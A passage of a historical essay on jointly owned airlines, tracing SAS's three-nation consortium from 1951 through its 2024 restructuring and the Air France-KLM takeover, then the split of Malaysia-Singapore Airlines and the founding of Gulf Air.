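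SAS needed the money because it had lost 84 million kronor in 1959/60, and its own capital had fallen to about 7 per cent of its assets. The change to jets had brought one-off costs of 35 to 40 million, and actual and likely losses on stakes in other airlines came to another 60 to 70 million. Foreign governments were also restricting its flights.

The states had prepared for losses from the start. Under an agreement of December 1951, each parent could claim a limited sum from its government every year to cover a deficit, and had to repay it out of later profits. The first limits were 2.2 million Swedish kronor for ABA, 2 million Danish kroner for DDL and 2 million Norwegian kroner for DNL. The governments raised them in 1955 and 1959, but by the spring of 1961 no parent had made a claim. Kungl. Maj:t (1970) considered whether to continue the guarantee to ABA, so the guarantee outlasted the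 difficult early years that the governments had designed it for.

### Votes and the right to leave

The partners had equal votes despite their unequal shares. Under the 1951 agreement, the SAS board consisted of all the members of the parent airlines' boards, but each parent could cast at most six votes. A simple majority decided, and the chair had the casting vote in a tie. Any two parents could therefore outvote the third by 12 to 6, so Denmark and Norway together could overrule Sweden. Sweden accepted these rules without insisting on control in proportion to its money.

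Only a few decisions required unanimity. The chair and vice-chair rotated among the countries every year unless the whole board agreed otherwise, and a parent needed the consent of the other two before it could transfer its share or compete with SAS. If a board meeting lacked a quorum, any parent could demand a second one, at which representatives of only two parents were enough. So no single parent could stop the board's work by staying away, the way Nyerere in effect stopped the East African Authority's.

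By 1962 the SAS board had 32 members, the same number as Air Afrique's in 1999, and a committee of outside experts called it far too cumbersome. The owners transferred management to a board of six, two from each country (Kungl. Maj:t, 1962). The old board became a supervisory assembly, which still chose the location of the head office. The new board could not make decisions that required more capital from the owners.

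A parent could not leave at will, but it could withdraw if its partners outvoted it on an expansion that needed more capital or on a large reduction in SAS's activities. It had to give notice within a month and left six months later. The other two could also expel a parent that broke the agreement or became so weak financially that its share of the debts threatened them.

The price a departing parent received for its share depended on why it left. Suppose SAS's accounts showed net assets of 140 million kronor, but an orderly sale would raise 175 million. If Norway left after losing a vote on expansion, it would receive two-sevenths of the higher figure, or 50 million. If its partners expelled it for breaking the agreement, it could get no more than two-sevenths of the lower one, or 40 million. Neither payment would include goodwill, the value of SAS's name and customers. Sweden and Denmark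 could then continue under the SAS name with three-fifths and two-fifths of the shares. Any dispute between the parents over these terms would go to three arbitrators for a decision, one chosen by the head of each country's supreme court.

These rules made leaving possible but unattractive. They also settled in advance most of the questions that Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda argued over until 1984.

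### The renewals

The agreement originally ran until 30 September 1975, and the parents had to begin talks about its future at least a year before then. In 1959, sixteen years before it was due to expire, they extended it to 1985. One reason was to help SAS get long-term loans. A bank lending for jets would have wanted to know that the three parents would still be together when the last payment was due.

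Later extensions moved the end date to 2020. A version of SAS's *Consortium Agreement* (1951) prepared for the 2019 shareholders' meeting gives 2040 as the proposed new end date. That version lists nine sets of amendments between 1956 and 2012 but omits the 1959 extension, so the list can't be relied on to date the other extensions. The parents did, however, renew the agreement more than once without changing the 3:2:2 formula.

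### Copenhagen, Stockholm and Oslo

SAS's first Atlantic flights started at Bromma and stopped in Oslo or Copenhagen on the way. The airline also planned a hub at Stavanger, on Norway's west coast, partly because it had the only suitable runway for the Boeing Stratocruisers that SAS had ordered. SAS then sold the aircraft to BOAC, and nothing came of the plan.

Copenhagen had the best location for a hub. A passenger from Oslo to Rome could change planes there with hardly any detour, whereas changing in Stockholm would have added about 1,000 kilometres to a trip from Copenhagen to Rome. The office that ran the European pool was also in Copenhagen, partly because of the strike at Bromma. In October 1950 the negotiators gave the head office to Stockholm on the understanding that Copenhagen would be the main hub. SAS's flights over the Arctic, to Los Angeles from 1954 and Tokyo from 1957, made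 Copenhagen even more important. Passengers from Los Angeles could fly on from Copenhagen to other European cities at no extra fare.

Norway got neither the hub nor the head office, and the negotiators feared that its parliament would reject the merger. They therefore agreed to divide the maintenance work among the three countries in the ratio 3:2:2, even though a single large workshop would have been cheaper. Each government also wanted enough aircraft mechanics at home in case of war.

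The main agreement required SAS to follow sound business principles, and allowed it to balance jobs and work among the countries only as far as those principles permitted. But in a separate document of 28 October 1950, the parent companies agreed that business principles would sometimes have to give way to national interests and SAS's Scandinavian character. The bill that the Swedish government sent to parliament three weeks later included the main agreement but not the separate document.

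The planners' staff estimates suggest why Norway cared so much about the workshops.

| | Sweden | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership share | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Planned office staff, with the head office in Stockholm | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Workshop and hangar staff, 1950 | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| Expected ticket sales within Scandinavia, 1951 | 50% | 27% | 23% |

These percentages come from figures in Kungl. Maj:t, using the midpoint where the planners gave a range. Norway's share of the office jobs was well below its ownership share, as the Norwegian critics had feared, but its share of the workshop jobs was closer. Sweden could also complain, because it provided half of the sales in Scandinavia but had only a third of the votes and did not get the hub. But its official criticism in 1950 was mainly about money. The Statskontoret, an agency that advised on public finances, disliked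 subsidising foreign flights. It could accept the guarantee only if the government thought closer Nordic co-operation especially important, and it assumed that the other two states would make the same commitment.

Dividing the work in this way became harder to defend when SAS lost money. The 1961 committee, chaired by the Norwegian lawyer Jens Hauge, wanted SAS to decide on business grounds where to put its workshops and head office. It saw no real reason to let national prestige affect such decisions, and recommended that the parents formally abandon the parts of the side document that conflicted with this. The governments had already attached a similar condition to the new capital, even if it meant that some countries got less of the work than they had expected. But SAS could not change everything at once, because its contracts with the pilots obliged it to aim for a 3:2:2 balance among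 the three nationalities until February 1967.

Copenhagen remained the main hub. In 2022 several Danish parties agreed on continued state ownership of SAS. The text of their agreement, Finansministeriet's *Statens medejerskab af SAS AB* (2022), lists the hub's value to Danish exports and jobs as a reason.

### How other governments accepted SAS

Foreign governments could accept SAS because, on paper, they were dealing with three national airlines. Norway licensed DNL, SAS's Norwegian parent, which was half owned by the Norwegian state, and DNL used its licence through SAS. The same was true of the Danish and Swedish parents.

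The parents also remained the registered owners of the aircraft. The planners of 1950 wrote that SAS would own them, but the Swedish civil aviation board pointed out that SAS could not, because it was not a legal person with a home in any of the three countries.

The governments had to co-operate as well. In December 1951 they signed an agreement on civil aviation that was to last as long as SAS did. When they negotiated with other countries, they usually sought three nearly identical agreements and an exchange of notes allowing each parent airline to use the others' aircraft and crews. Without those notes, a foreign official might have objected to a Swedish captain landing a Norwegian plane on a route licensed to the Danish parent.

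SAS got many of its long-haul rights fairly easily in the late 1940s, when there were few airlines and demand was high. Later, one country after another limited the number of flights and seats SAS could offer. Kungl. Maj:t attributes much of the difficulty to the small home market. Scandinavia had only 15 million people and lay at the edge of Europe, so most foreign airlines had little interest in the rights they could get in return. Foreign governments seem to have objected more to how much SAS flew than to who owned it.

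Nationality still mattered in 2001, when the states and private investors exchanged their shares in the three parent companies for shares in a single holding company. Regeringen's *Förändring av aktiestrukturen i SAS* (2001), the Swedish government's bill, asked parliament to approve the exchange. The consortium and its parents continued to exist under the new company. According to Samferdselsdepartementet, Norway's transport ministry, the holding company's articles would allow it to limit foreign ownership if non-Scandinavians were likely to acquire more than half, in order to protect traffic rights outside the European Economic Area. The Swedish state began with 21.4 per cent of the holding company and the Danish and Norwegian states with 14.3 per cent each. These stakes were half of each country's share in the consortium, which was three-sevenths for Sweden and two-sevenths each for Denmark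 and Norway.

### Why SAS lasted

The Scandinavian countries only partly trusted each other, though people often give trust as the reason SAS lasted. They trusted each other's courts and expected each other to pay, but Denmark and Norway did not trust Sweden with a majority in 1946. Just before the merger, the three countries also disagreed about defence, their most important political question. Talks on a Scandinavian defence union failed early in 1949, and that April Denmark and Norway signed the North Atlantic Treaty while Sweden stayed neutral. To deal with this, the parent airlines added written rules in 1956 for a war in which one or two of them could not operate, so that the others could carry on for the common account and settle up afterwards. SAS also continued after 1973, when Denmark joined the European Economic Community and Norway, whose voters had rejected membership, did not.

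Similar incomes probably mattered in 1961, when all three owners could afford to pay. They explain less about 1950, when the Norwegian airline was insolvent and its government had to rescue it before it could take up its share. Wealth can also make it easier for a partner to leave. Norway became a major oil producer in the 1970s and could have paid for its own airline, but it stayed in SAS.

Private shareholders helped at one decisive moment, when SILA pushed the Swedish government towards a compromise in 1946. They also provided the chair and vice-chairs of the SAS board for at least its first ten years, which may have kept ministers at a distance. But DDL and DNL were more than 80 per cent private when they made their large losses in the late 1940s, and the states put in most of the new money. ABA's private owners were also patient, going without a dividend from the time SAS took over the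 company's flights until at least 1961. This is less surprising given a 1948 agreement that required the Swedish state to buy their shares if the holders of more than half of them asked it to.

Protected routes helped SAS at home. The three states directed nearly all their scheduled international flights to it, though the arrangement did not cover charter flights. The main exception was a Far East licence that Norway gave to the private airline Braathens SAFE in 1949. SAS had to plan its own Asian flights with Danish and Swedish crews and could not start them from Oslo. Norway let the licence lapse in 1954, which removed a possible rival to SAS as the country's national carrier. But protection at home did not prevent the loss of 1959/60, and SAS did not break up when European governments opened their markets to competition in the 1990s.

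The fixed shares better explain why SAS lasted. From 1946 to 2001 the partners never changed the 3:2:2 ratio, so they did not have to argue about ownership each time one country's traffic grew faster than another's. Each also knew in advance what share of any new capital it would have to provide. But dividing workshops and jobs by the same ratio raised costs, and the partners began to loosen that arrangement after 1961. SAS probably lasted because its owners kept the ownership shares fixed and were willing to change most other things. They also had good reason to compromise in 1950, since all three airlines were losing money and none had a promising future alone.

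### Alcazar

The partners shared SAS successfully, but the airline's attempt in 1993 to merge with KLM, Swissair and Austrian Airlines, code-named Alcazar, failed. SAS, KLM and Swissair would each have owned 30 per cent, and Austrian Airlines 10 per cent.

In 1958 SAS and Swissair agreed to divide the maintenance of their jets. SAS looked after the DC-8s and Caravelles, and Swissair the Convair Coronados. KLM joined them in a similar arrangement for the Boeing 747 in 1969. These agreements saved money without requiring any partner to give up its airline or share another's losses.

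The talks collapsed in November 1993. The best-known obstacle was the choice of an American partner, since KLM owned part of Northwest Airlines while Swissair had an alliance with Delta. In 1950 the Scandinavians had given the hub to one country, the head office to another and extra workshop jobs to a third. An American partner was much harder to divide, because the merged airline would have needed to send its passengers to one network. Each of the three larger airlines could also keep flying under its own name if the talks failed, whereas DNL could hardly have done so in 1950 without more state money.

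## SAS after the consortium, 2001 to 2026

After the Alcazar talks failed, SAS was still awkward to invest in. Its three parent companies, by then called SAS Danmark, SAS Norge and SAS Sverige, were listed separately on the stock market, so investors had to choose between them even though all three owned parts of the same airline. In 2001 the owners replaced these shares with shares in a single new company, SAS AB. This made SAS easier to finance, but it also made it much easier for a state to leave.

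### One company with one share

Shareholders in the three parent companies exchanged each of their shares for one in SAS AB, which began trading in Stockholm, Copenhagen and Oslo on 6 July 2001. Before then, investors were spread over three small markets, and the price of a share in the same business could differ between them. To raise capital, SAS had needed all three parents to provide money at the same time, in the ratio 3:2:2. SAS AB could sell one kind of share to anyone, or use its own shares to buy another airline.

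The states together held half of SAS AB, in the same proportions as before, but their votes were no longer equal. Votes now followed shares, so the Swedish state had one and a half times as many as either Denmark or Norway. Denmark and Norway could no longer overrule Sweden without support from private shareholders, who held the other half of the votes. The consortium agreement continued, but its voting rules no longer protected any of the states because one company now owned all the parties to it.

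The states' obligations also shrank. The parent companies had been liable for all of SAS's debts, with state guarantees behind them, but shareholders in a limited company risk only what they paid for their shares. SAS AB could ask the states for more money, but each was free to refuse.

Leaving also became simpler. A state could now sell its shares on the stock exchange instead of going through the consortium's withdrawal procedure.

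### Low-cost airlines and the national companies

By 2001 any airline from the European Economic Area (EEA) could fly almost any route within it, and low-cost carriers were taking passengers from established airlines. That December SAS bought Braathens, its main Norwegian rival. The purchase did not protect SAS for long, because Norwegian Air Shuttle began low-cost domestic flights the following year.

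In 2004 SAS divided its main airline into four companies, one each for Sweden, Denmark and Norway, and a fourth, SAS Scandinavian International, for long-haul flights. The Norwegian company was at first called SAS Braathens. The division probably made it easier to see which market was losing money and to bargain with each country's unions. But it also brought back some of the duplicated management that the founders had merged their airlines to remove. SAS reversed the division in 2009, under a savings programme called Core SAS.

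Under the programme, SAS also sold its stakes in foreign airlines, including British Midland and airBaltic. It agreed to sell more than 80 per cent of the Spanish airline Spanair to Catalan investors, but still had to write off 1.7 billion Swedish kronor when Spanair collapsed in January 2012.

In 2017 SAS moved some work out of Scandinavia by setting up an Irish subsidiary to fly nine Airbus A320neos with crews based in London and Málaga. The Swedish cabin crew union accused SAS of trying to avoid paying decent salaries. SAS could no longer afford to divide its jobs among the three countries in the way the founders had agreed in 1950.

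### Who paid for the losses

SAS twice asked its shareholders for money during the financial crisis, and all three states paid. The table's amounts for 2009 and 2010 are calculated from the number and price of the new shares and each state's holding. The 2020 amounts are the most the European Commission allowed the two governments to contribute.

| Billion Swedish kronor | All shareholders | Sweden | Denmark | Norway |
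|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share issue, 2009 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share issue, 2010 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| State rescue, 2020 (maximum) | – | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The first two share issues raised about 11 billion kronor. SAS lost about 11.5 billion between 2008 and 2010, so the new money roughly covered the losses and left little for new aircraft.

In November 2012 the owners and banks said they would give further support only if SAS made deeper cuts. After more than a week of negotiations, the unions accepted longer hours, smaller pensions and pay cuts of 12 to 20 per cent. SAS then received a credit line of 3.5 billion kronor, half of it from banks and the rest from the three states and a Wallenberg foundation. In 2014 it raised another 3.5 billion by selling preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Air Afrique's owners had failed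 to reach a similar agreement with staff, and most of them did not contribute when the airline asked for capital.

### Norway sells, 2018

Norway and Sweden each sold about a fifth of their shares in 2016. On 27 June 2018 the Norwegian government announced that it had sold the rest of its stake, 9.88 per cent of the company. It said the state had no particular reason to own part of SAS. Its ownership policy already classed SAS as a company the state held only for profit.

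Norway had cared much more about its part in SAS in 1950, but the reasons for owning an airline had since weakened. Norwegian Air Shuttle had become a large carrier, and other European airlines could also serve the country. Traffic rights outside Europe also depended less on national ownership. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against the nationality clauses in the air agreements that Denmark, Sweden and six other EU members had signed with the United States. Norway joined the EU's own agreement with the United States in 2011.

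Norway also sold at a good time. SAS made a pre-tax profit of 2 billion kronor in 2018, its best result of the decade. If Norway had kept its shares and contributed to the 2020 rescue at the same rate as Sweden, it would have had to pay up to 3.3 billion kronor.

### The pandemic and Sweden's refusal

SAS stopped most of its flights in March 2020 and temporarily laid off 90 per cent of its staff. It carried almost 30 million passengers in 2019 but only 7.6 million in 2021. Its pre-tax losses from 2020 to 2023 came to 30 billion kronor, nearly three times what it had raised in the share issues of 2009 and 2010.

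Norway contributed to the rescue by guaranteeing 90 per cent of 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner in loans to SAS, under a scheme that also covered other airlines with Norwegian licences. This helped to keep Norway's flights going without the state buying back any shares. Sweden and Denmark provided the new capital, and each ended up with 21.8 per cent of SAS. In 2021 the two governments added a credit line of 3 billion Swedish kronor, half from each.

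In 2022 SAS wanted to raise at least 9.5 billion kronor more and convert about 20 billion kronor of debt into shares. On 7 June the Swedish government announced that it would not put in new capital and did not aim to be a long-term shareholder. Denmark chose to remain an owner.

The two governments held the same number of shares, but Denmark had more to gain from another rescue. If SAS shrank, Copenhagen would lose connecting passengers and long-haul routes, which another airline might not replace. Stockholm would lose flights too, but it had fewer such connections. Sweden also had the head office, in Solna outside Stockholm, but evidently did not consider it worth another few billion kronor.

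### Bankruptcy without a break-up

Nearly 1,000 SAS pilots went on strike on 4 July 2022. The next day the company filed for Chapter 11 protection in the United States. A company in Chapter 11 keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors, and the court prevents them from seizing its property. Air Afrique had no such protection when creditors took its four Airbus A310s in 1998.

SAS used the time to cut its costs. In September 2022 it announced that it would return at least ten aircraft to their owners, five of them long-haul. Russia had closed its airspace, so flights to Asia took longer and attracted fewer passengers.

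When Air France-KLM (2023) agreed to invest in SAS, it explained that creditors first had to vote on a reorganisation plan and a US court had to approve it. SAS could then apply for a reorganisation in Sweden that would cancel all its existing shares. The US court approved the plan in March 2024, the European Commission in June and a Stockholm court in July. Air France-KLM (2024) completed its purchase of a minority stake on 28 August.

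*SAS Enters a New Era After Successfully Exiting Restructuring Proceedings* (Adams, 2024) reports that the new owners invested $1.2 billion. They paid $475 million for new shares, and the rest was debt that they could convert into shares. The new shares gave them about 86 per cent of the company, which implies that all of SAS's shares were worth only about $550 million.

More than 250,000 shareholders lost their whole investment in the reorganisation, including the Swedish state and the Wallenbergs, whose airline had helped to found SAS in 1946. Denmark's old shares were cancelled too, and it had to pay for the new ones that gave it about a quarter of SAS, a stake it is often said to have kept.

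| State's share of SAS AB | Sweden | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | 21.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| After Norway's sale, 2018 | 14.8% | 14.2% | 0 |
| After the 2020 rescue | 21.8% | 21.8% | 0 |
| June 2025 | 0 | 26.4% | 0 |

The figure of 26.4 per cent for Denmark's stake comes from Air France-KLM (2025). Some accounts still use 25.8 per cent, the stake in the plan announced in 2023.

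The largest new shareholder was Castlelake, an American investment firm, with 32 per cent. It could not have taken a majority, because EU law requires European owners to hold more than half of an EU airline and to control it. Denmark, Air France-KLM and the Danish investor Lind Invest together held 54.9 per cent. The old nationality rule therefore still limited who could own SAS, but it now applied to Europe as a whole.

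### Air France-KLM's plan to take control

In July 2025 Air France-KLM announced that it would buy all the SAS shares held by Castlelake and Lind Invest, raising its stake from 19.9 to 60.5 per cent. Denmark would keep its shares and board seats, but Air France-KLM would appoint most of the board. The two sides would set the price at completion, based on SAS's latest earnings and debt.

Air France-KLM gave SAS's "successful turnaround" as a reason for the purchase, but the evidence of a turnaround was still mixed. SAS reported a net profit of nearly 1.6 billion kronor for 2024 despite an operating loss of about 2.1 billion. The profit presumably came from debts that its creditors had written off.

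Air France-KLM hoped to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026. That August, *Air France-KLM’s SAS deal timetable hinges on avoiding in-depth EU probe* (Hirst and Comte, 2026) reported that no European airline deal of this size had avoided an in-depth investigation in a decade. Air France-KLM could try to avoid one by offering the European Commission concessions early, but it might then have to give up more than it would after a full investigation. In airline mergers, these concessions usually include take-off and landing slots for competitors on routes that both merging airlines fly.

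The timetable for Air France-KLM's purchase of SAS slipped. On 3 December 2026 Air France-KLM announced that it would rename itself Aravel Group, and B.T.'s *SAS' kommende ejer planlægger et navneskift* (2026) reported that SAS was due to join the group in 2027. The purchase still needed regulatory approval, according to Comiteau's *Air France-KLM to rebrand as Aravel Group* (2026). The new name partly refers to the Caravelle, the French jet that Air France and SAS introduced in 1959. SAS is to keep its own name and identity within the group.

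The promises about hubs are fairly general. SAS's chief executive, Anko van der Werff, said the deal would make Copenhagen "our global hub for the region" while SAS kept "strong and strategic operations" in Oslo and Stockholm (SAS (2025)). His statement sets no minimum number of routes, aircraft or jobs in any of the three cities. SAS had already announced 15 new destinations from Copenhagen in September 2024, a month after Sweden stopped being an owner. Copenhagen was the best-placed hub anyway, so Sweden's departure may have made little difference to that decision.

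Copenhagen's position within the larger group is less certain. Air France-KLM already has hubs in Paris and Amsterdam, and a passenger from Oslo to New York could change planes in either city instead of Copenhagen. Denmark will have board seats and can object if the group moves long-haul flights elsewhere, but with 26.4 per cent of the shares it cannot outvote the majority owner.

The French and Dutch states will also own part of SAS indirectly, through Air France-KLM. In 2025 the French state owned about 28 per cent of Air France-KLM and the Dutch state about 9 per cent. If they keep those stakes, the purchase will give them the equivalent of about 17 and 5.5 per cent of SAS. Three states will then again own parts of the airline, but only Denmark is Scandinavian.

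### What survived

The three Scandinavian states owned SAS together for 72 years, counting their stakes in its parent companies, and Sweden and Denmark remained joint owners for another six. SAS has continued as a joint operation since then, flying under one name with a head office in Sweden and a main hub in Denmark. It carried about 25 million passengers in 2024.

Neither Norway nor Sweden broke up SAS when it left, whereas the owners of East African Airways took more than seven years to divide its property. The Norwegian government sold its shares to other investors, and SAS kept the aircraft and staff. Sweden lost much more money because the courts cancelled its shares, and it received no claim to part of the fleet in return. Neither government set up a national airline to replace SAS.

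The 2001 change helped because it gave each state shares it could sell without affecting the airline's operations. But the form of the company explains only part of the difference. A Norwegian or Swedish government that left SAS could rely on other airlines to serve its country under European rules. Tanzania and Uganda had no comparable market in 1977. If they had sold their shares in East African Airways to Kenya, they would have depended on a Kenyan airline based in Nairobi, which they had been trying to avoid.

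## Malaysia-Singapore Airlines and Gulf Air

Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA) is the best evidence that profits do not always keep a joint airline together. Its two owners decided to split it in January 1971, when it was earning record profits. East African Airways and Air Afrique, by contrast, had both run out of cash when they closed, so profits might have kept their owners together. Gulf Air, which four Gulf governments shared from 1974, is a mixed case. It often lost money, but all three owners that left already had airlines of their own, and one left just after Gulf Air had returned to profit.

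### Two owners with 42.79 per cent each

Malaysia-Singapore Airlines began as Malayan Airways, which started flying from Singapore in 1947 under British owners. In 1963 Singapore joined Malaya, Sabah and Sarawak to form Malaysia, and the company became Malaysian Airways. Malaysia expelled Singapore in 1965. The airline then served two countries, but its headquarters, main workshops and hub were all in Singapore.

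In May 1966 the governments of Malaysia and Singapore signed a ten-year agreement to share the airline, which soon became Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA). Each government held 42.79 per cent, according to *The End of Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA)* (Saifuddin and Sundara Raja, 2023), a history based on Malaysian, British and Australian archives. Brunei's government, BOAC, Qantas and two shipping companies held the other 14.42 per cent.

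The governments hoped to copy the success of SAS, according to The Milelion's *MSA* (2021), a travel blog post that draws on Straits Times reports from the period. But SAS had three partners, and any two could outvote the third. At MSA, neither government could outvote the other without help from small shareholders such as BOAC and Qantas, which needed landing rights in both countries and so had good reason to stay out of a quarrel.

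MSA did very well commercially. The amounts in this table are in millions of dollars. It is unclear from the accounts whether these are Malaysian or Singapore dollars, but the two currencies exchanged at par until 1973.

| Financial year | Revenue | Pre-tax profit | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966/67 | 68.1 | −0.006 | 712,000 |
| 1967/68 | 90.9 | 2.3 | 824,000 |
| 1968/69 | 124.0 | 9.5 | 1,005,000 |
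| 1969/70 | 174.2 | 19.4 | 1,264,000 |
| 1970/71 | 225.5 | 42.5 | 1,556,000 |

The accounts that Saifuddin and Sundara Raja reprint show that MSA lost $6,000 in its first year, although they write that it lost $6 million. By 1970/71 the airline's profit before tax was 19 per cent of revenue. It needed to fill 45 per cent of its capacity to break even, and it was filling 55 per cent.

### Domestic routes, workshops and jobs

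Malaysia wanted Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA) to add domestic flights because the country's roads were poor and the South China Sea separated the peninsula from Sabah and Sarawak. Passengers flying between the two halves of the country often had to stop in Singapore, by then a separate country. Singapore had no domestic routes and wanted MSA to grow internationally.

Keith Hamilton, MSA's managing director, said that flights to Alor Setar, Kuala Terengganu and Kuantan lost money, but that the routes to Sabah and Sarawak made money. Singapore bore 43 per cent of the loss on a route such as Kuantan and got almost nothing from the service. It argued that if Malaysia wanted unprofitable flights, the Malaysian government should pay for them. The East African governors had adopted the same rule in 1945.

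The cost of Malaysia's rural flights was probably small for an airline earning $42.5 million a year. Malaysia's own airline later paid for them out of profits on other routes and still made money for nine years. MSA could have afforded to do the same, but Singapore did not want to pay nearly half the cost.

The governments came closer to agreement on workshops. Malaysia wanted an engineering base at Kuala Lumpur, where its citizens could train as aircraft engineers. Singapore objected that MSA's Boeing 707s flew only from Singapore, so a second workshop for them would waste money. Singapore eventually agreed to a base at Subang, Kuala Lumpur's airport, for the small Fokker Friendships. Malaysia had to pay for the building and keep maintenance costs no higher than in Singapore.

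Jobs were a harder issue because most of the posts were in Singapore. Under the 1966 agreement, jobs paying more than $750 a month were open to both nationalities, but Malaysians needed work permits for the rest. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, did not want to provide housing, schools and medical care for large numbers of low-paid foreign workers. He offered to recruit air hostesses and better-qualified staff equally from the two countries. He also pointed out, fairly, that many of the Singaporean employees had come from Malaya and changed their citizenship, but this did not help Malaysians looking for work in 1970.

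According to The Milelion, another Malaysian grievance was that all money from overseas ticket sales went through the Singapore headquarters, an arrangement Singapore defended as efficient. The two countries had issued separate currencies since 1967, so Malaysia probably also worried that Singapore's banks were getting the airline's foreign exchange. In East Africa, the host state's partners held back ticket money. There is no sign that Malaysia did this, and MSA was never short of cash.

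### The decision to separate

The idea of a split predated 1971. In September 1968, Hamilton and an Australian diplomat discussed dividing the airline's operations. That month, Malaysia's prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, complained that MSA was making decisions without Malaysia's knowledge. Two years of talks followed without an agreement on who should decide what.

The board meetings were bitter. Robert Kuok, the Malaysian businessman who chaired them, recalled that whenever one side proposed a resolution, the other looked for a hidden purpose in it. He asked the Singapore minister Goh Keng Swee to restrain Singapore's directors, who Kuok thought argued much better than the Malaysians. Kuok eventually resigned, and the governments replaced him with two chairmen, the governor of Malaysia's central bank and the Singapore official J. Y. Pillay. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Kuok* (2017),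 he compared the pair to a mongoose and a cobra.

Kuok thought Singapore forced the split. In memoirs quoted by Malay Mail (2017), he writes that its government had realised that the future of the business was in international traffic through Singapore, and that it no longer needed the Malaysian routes. His account deserves some weight because he didn't favour his own country's side, and he wrote that nearly all the contribution to running the airline efficiently came from Singapore. But the letters that Saifuddin and Sundara Raja found show Lee making concessions on workshops and recruitment, which would be odd if he had only wanted to drive Malaysia out. Saifuddin and Sundara Raja also think separation was a wise choice for Malaysia. Both governments probably came to prefer separation, and Singapore had more reason to hurry.

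After a last attempt to save MSA by creating a separate domestic airline for Malaysia failed, the company announced on 25 January 1971 that it would split in two. In March, a Singapore MP, Hwang Soo Jin, asked whether the two governments' "conflicting objectives" could be reconciled (Parliament of Singapore, *Order Paper*, 1971). The finance minister, Hon Sui Sen, answered that the differences were "irreconcilable, and parting unavoidable" (Ang, *A Great Way to Fly*, 2022).

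### Dividing a profitable airline

MSA kept flying for another twenty months while the governments divided it, and it opened a route to London in June 1971. Britain had resisted giving it landing rights until airport unions in Singapore began delaying BOAC's aircraft.

The negotiators had to divide 22 aircraft, along with the routes, offices and workshops. Singapore took the ten Boeing jets and two Friendships, and Malaysia took the rest, mostly Friendships. Singapore also kept the headquarters, the computer reservation system, the engineering base, most of the overseas offices and most of the international routes. Ang values the assets Singapore received at more than $180 million. Malaysia received a substantial payment in return, though Saifuddin and Sundara Raja don't give the amount.

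The division was unequal, but it fitted each government's plans, since the jets suited Singapore's long routes and the Friendships suited Malaysia's short ones. MSA was easier to divide because of the same disagreement that had made it so hard to run. As in East Africa, most of the property stayed where it was, but this time the two governments agreed on the terms before the joint airline stopped flying.

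Malaysia still had to find staff. Its new company, Malaysian Airline System (MAS), began with 3,286 employees, about half of them from MSA. It bought its own jets and started with nine Friendships and seven new Boeing 737s, according to The Star's *A mix of good and challenging times for MAS* (2022). It also hired Qantas as its adviser, and Hamilton, the former head of the joint airline, came back to lead the Qantas team.

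The worst argument was about the name. In January 1972 Singapore announced that its airline would be called Mercury Singapore Airlines, which would have let it keep the initials MSA. The joint airline had spent about S$30 million on publicity under those initials, and Malaysia accused Singapore of bad faith. The dispute held up talks on an air services agreement, which Singapore needed to keep flying to Kuala Lumpur. In June Singapore gave up the name and the initials, and both sides agreed to resume talks. Singapore Airlines (SIA) made its first flight on 1 October 1972, to Kuala Lumpur.

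### MAS and Singapore Airlines

Both successors did well at first. MAS made about M$98 million after tax in its first nine years, before losing M$39 million in 1981/82. By 1980 it served 25 airfields in rural Sabah and Sarawak, up from 17. But it did not remain the mainly domestic airline that Malaysia had wanted. In its first six months it earned M$34 million from domestic passengers and M$17 million from international ones. In 1981/82 the figures were M$173 million and M$579 million. MAS began flying to London in 1974, so Malaysia had also wanted long-haul routes, provided they started in Kuala Lumpur.

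SIA had no domestic market, and Lee told its staff in 1972 that he would close it if it did not make a profit. It reported its first annual net loss in the year ending March 2020. During the pandemic it raised S$22.4 billion, including S$15 billion from its shareholders, the largest of which is Singapore's state investment company. Malaysia's state investment fund had also rescued MAS. It took full ownership after the airline lost two aircraft in 2014, and moved the business to a new company the following year. Malaysia Airlines, as MAS is now called, made a profit of RM139 million in 2025.

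The separation did not ruin either airline, but it is unclear whether it made them better off. MSA's revenue was growing by about 30 per cent a year when the owners decided to divide it, and air travel in the region grew quickly for decades afterwards. A joint airline might have done just as well if its owners had been able to agree.

### Gulf Air's four equal shares

Gulf Air also began as a British-run company. A British pilot, Freddie Bosworth, founded Gulf Aviation in Bahrain in 1950, and BOAC soon became its main shareholder. In 1973 the governments of Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman agreed to buy BOAC's stake. Their Foundation Treaty of 1 January 1974 gave each a quarter of the airline and made it the official carrier of all four, as Ingram's *Gulf Air Company* recounts.

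In 1978 the four governments replaced the old English company with one created by a new agreement (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, *Legislative Decree No. (10) of 1978*, 1978). Each state subscribed 7 million Bahraini dinars and appointed three directors, and the chair rotated every year. The headquarters was in Bahrain, and Oman registered the aircraft. The member states exempted the company from all currency restrictions, which should have prevented disputes over transfers like the one at East African Airways.

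Gulf Air's owners shared out some of its other facilities too. The airline opened a large maintenance centre in Abu Dhabi in 1987 and an aviation college in Doha, Qatar's capital, in 1993. But Ingram writes that most of its employees in the mid-1990s were from Bahrain.

The other owners, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman, could in principle have moved the headquarters. The agreement required the votes of three-quarters of the shares, exactly what the three held together. They seem never to have tried. They would have had to agree on a new location, and each wanted its own hub.

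### Dubai and Emirates

Dubai did not own a share of Gulf Air. Abu Dhabi held its quarter on behalf of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation that includes Dubai, but each emirate runs its own aviation policy. Dubai wanted as many airlines as possible to use its airport, while Gulf Air sought protection from competitors and, according to the usual account, reduced its flights to Dubai in the mid-1980s. Dubai responded in 1985 by founding Emirates, which began with two aircraft leased from Pakistan International Airlines.

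Dubai owned no part of Gulf Air, so it had no investment to lose if Emirates hurt the airline. Gulf Air's profit fell by 30 per cent in Emirates' first year. It had made a record profit of $51.8 million in 1983, but lost $5.5 million in 1986. Falling oil revenues in the region also contributed to the decline. By 2002 Gulf Air's new chief executive, James Hogan, regarded Emirates as its main competitor.

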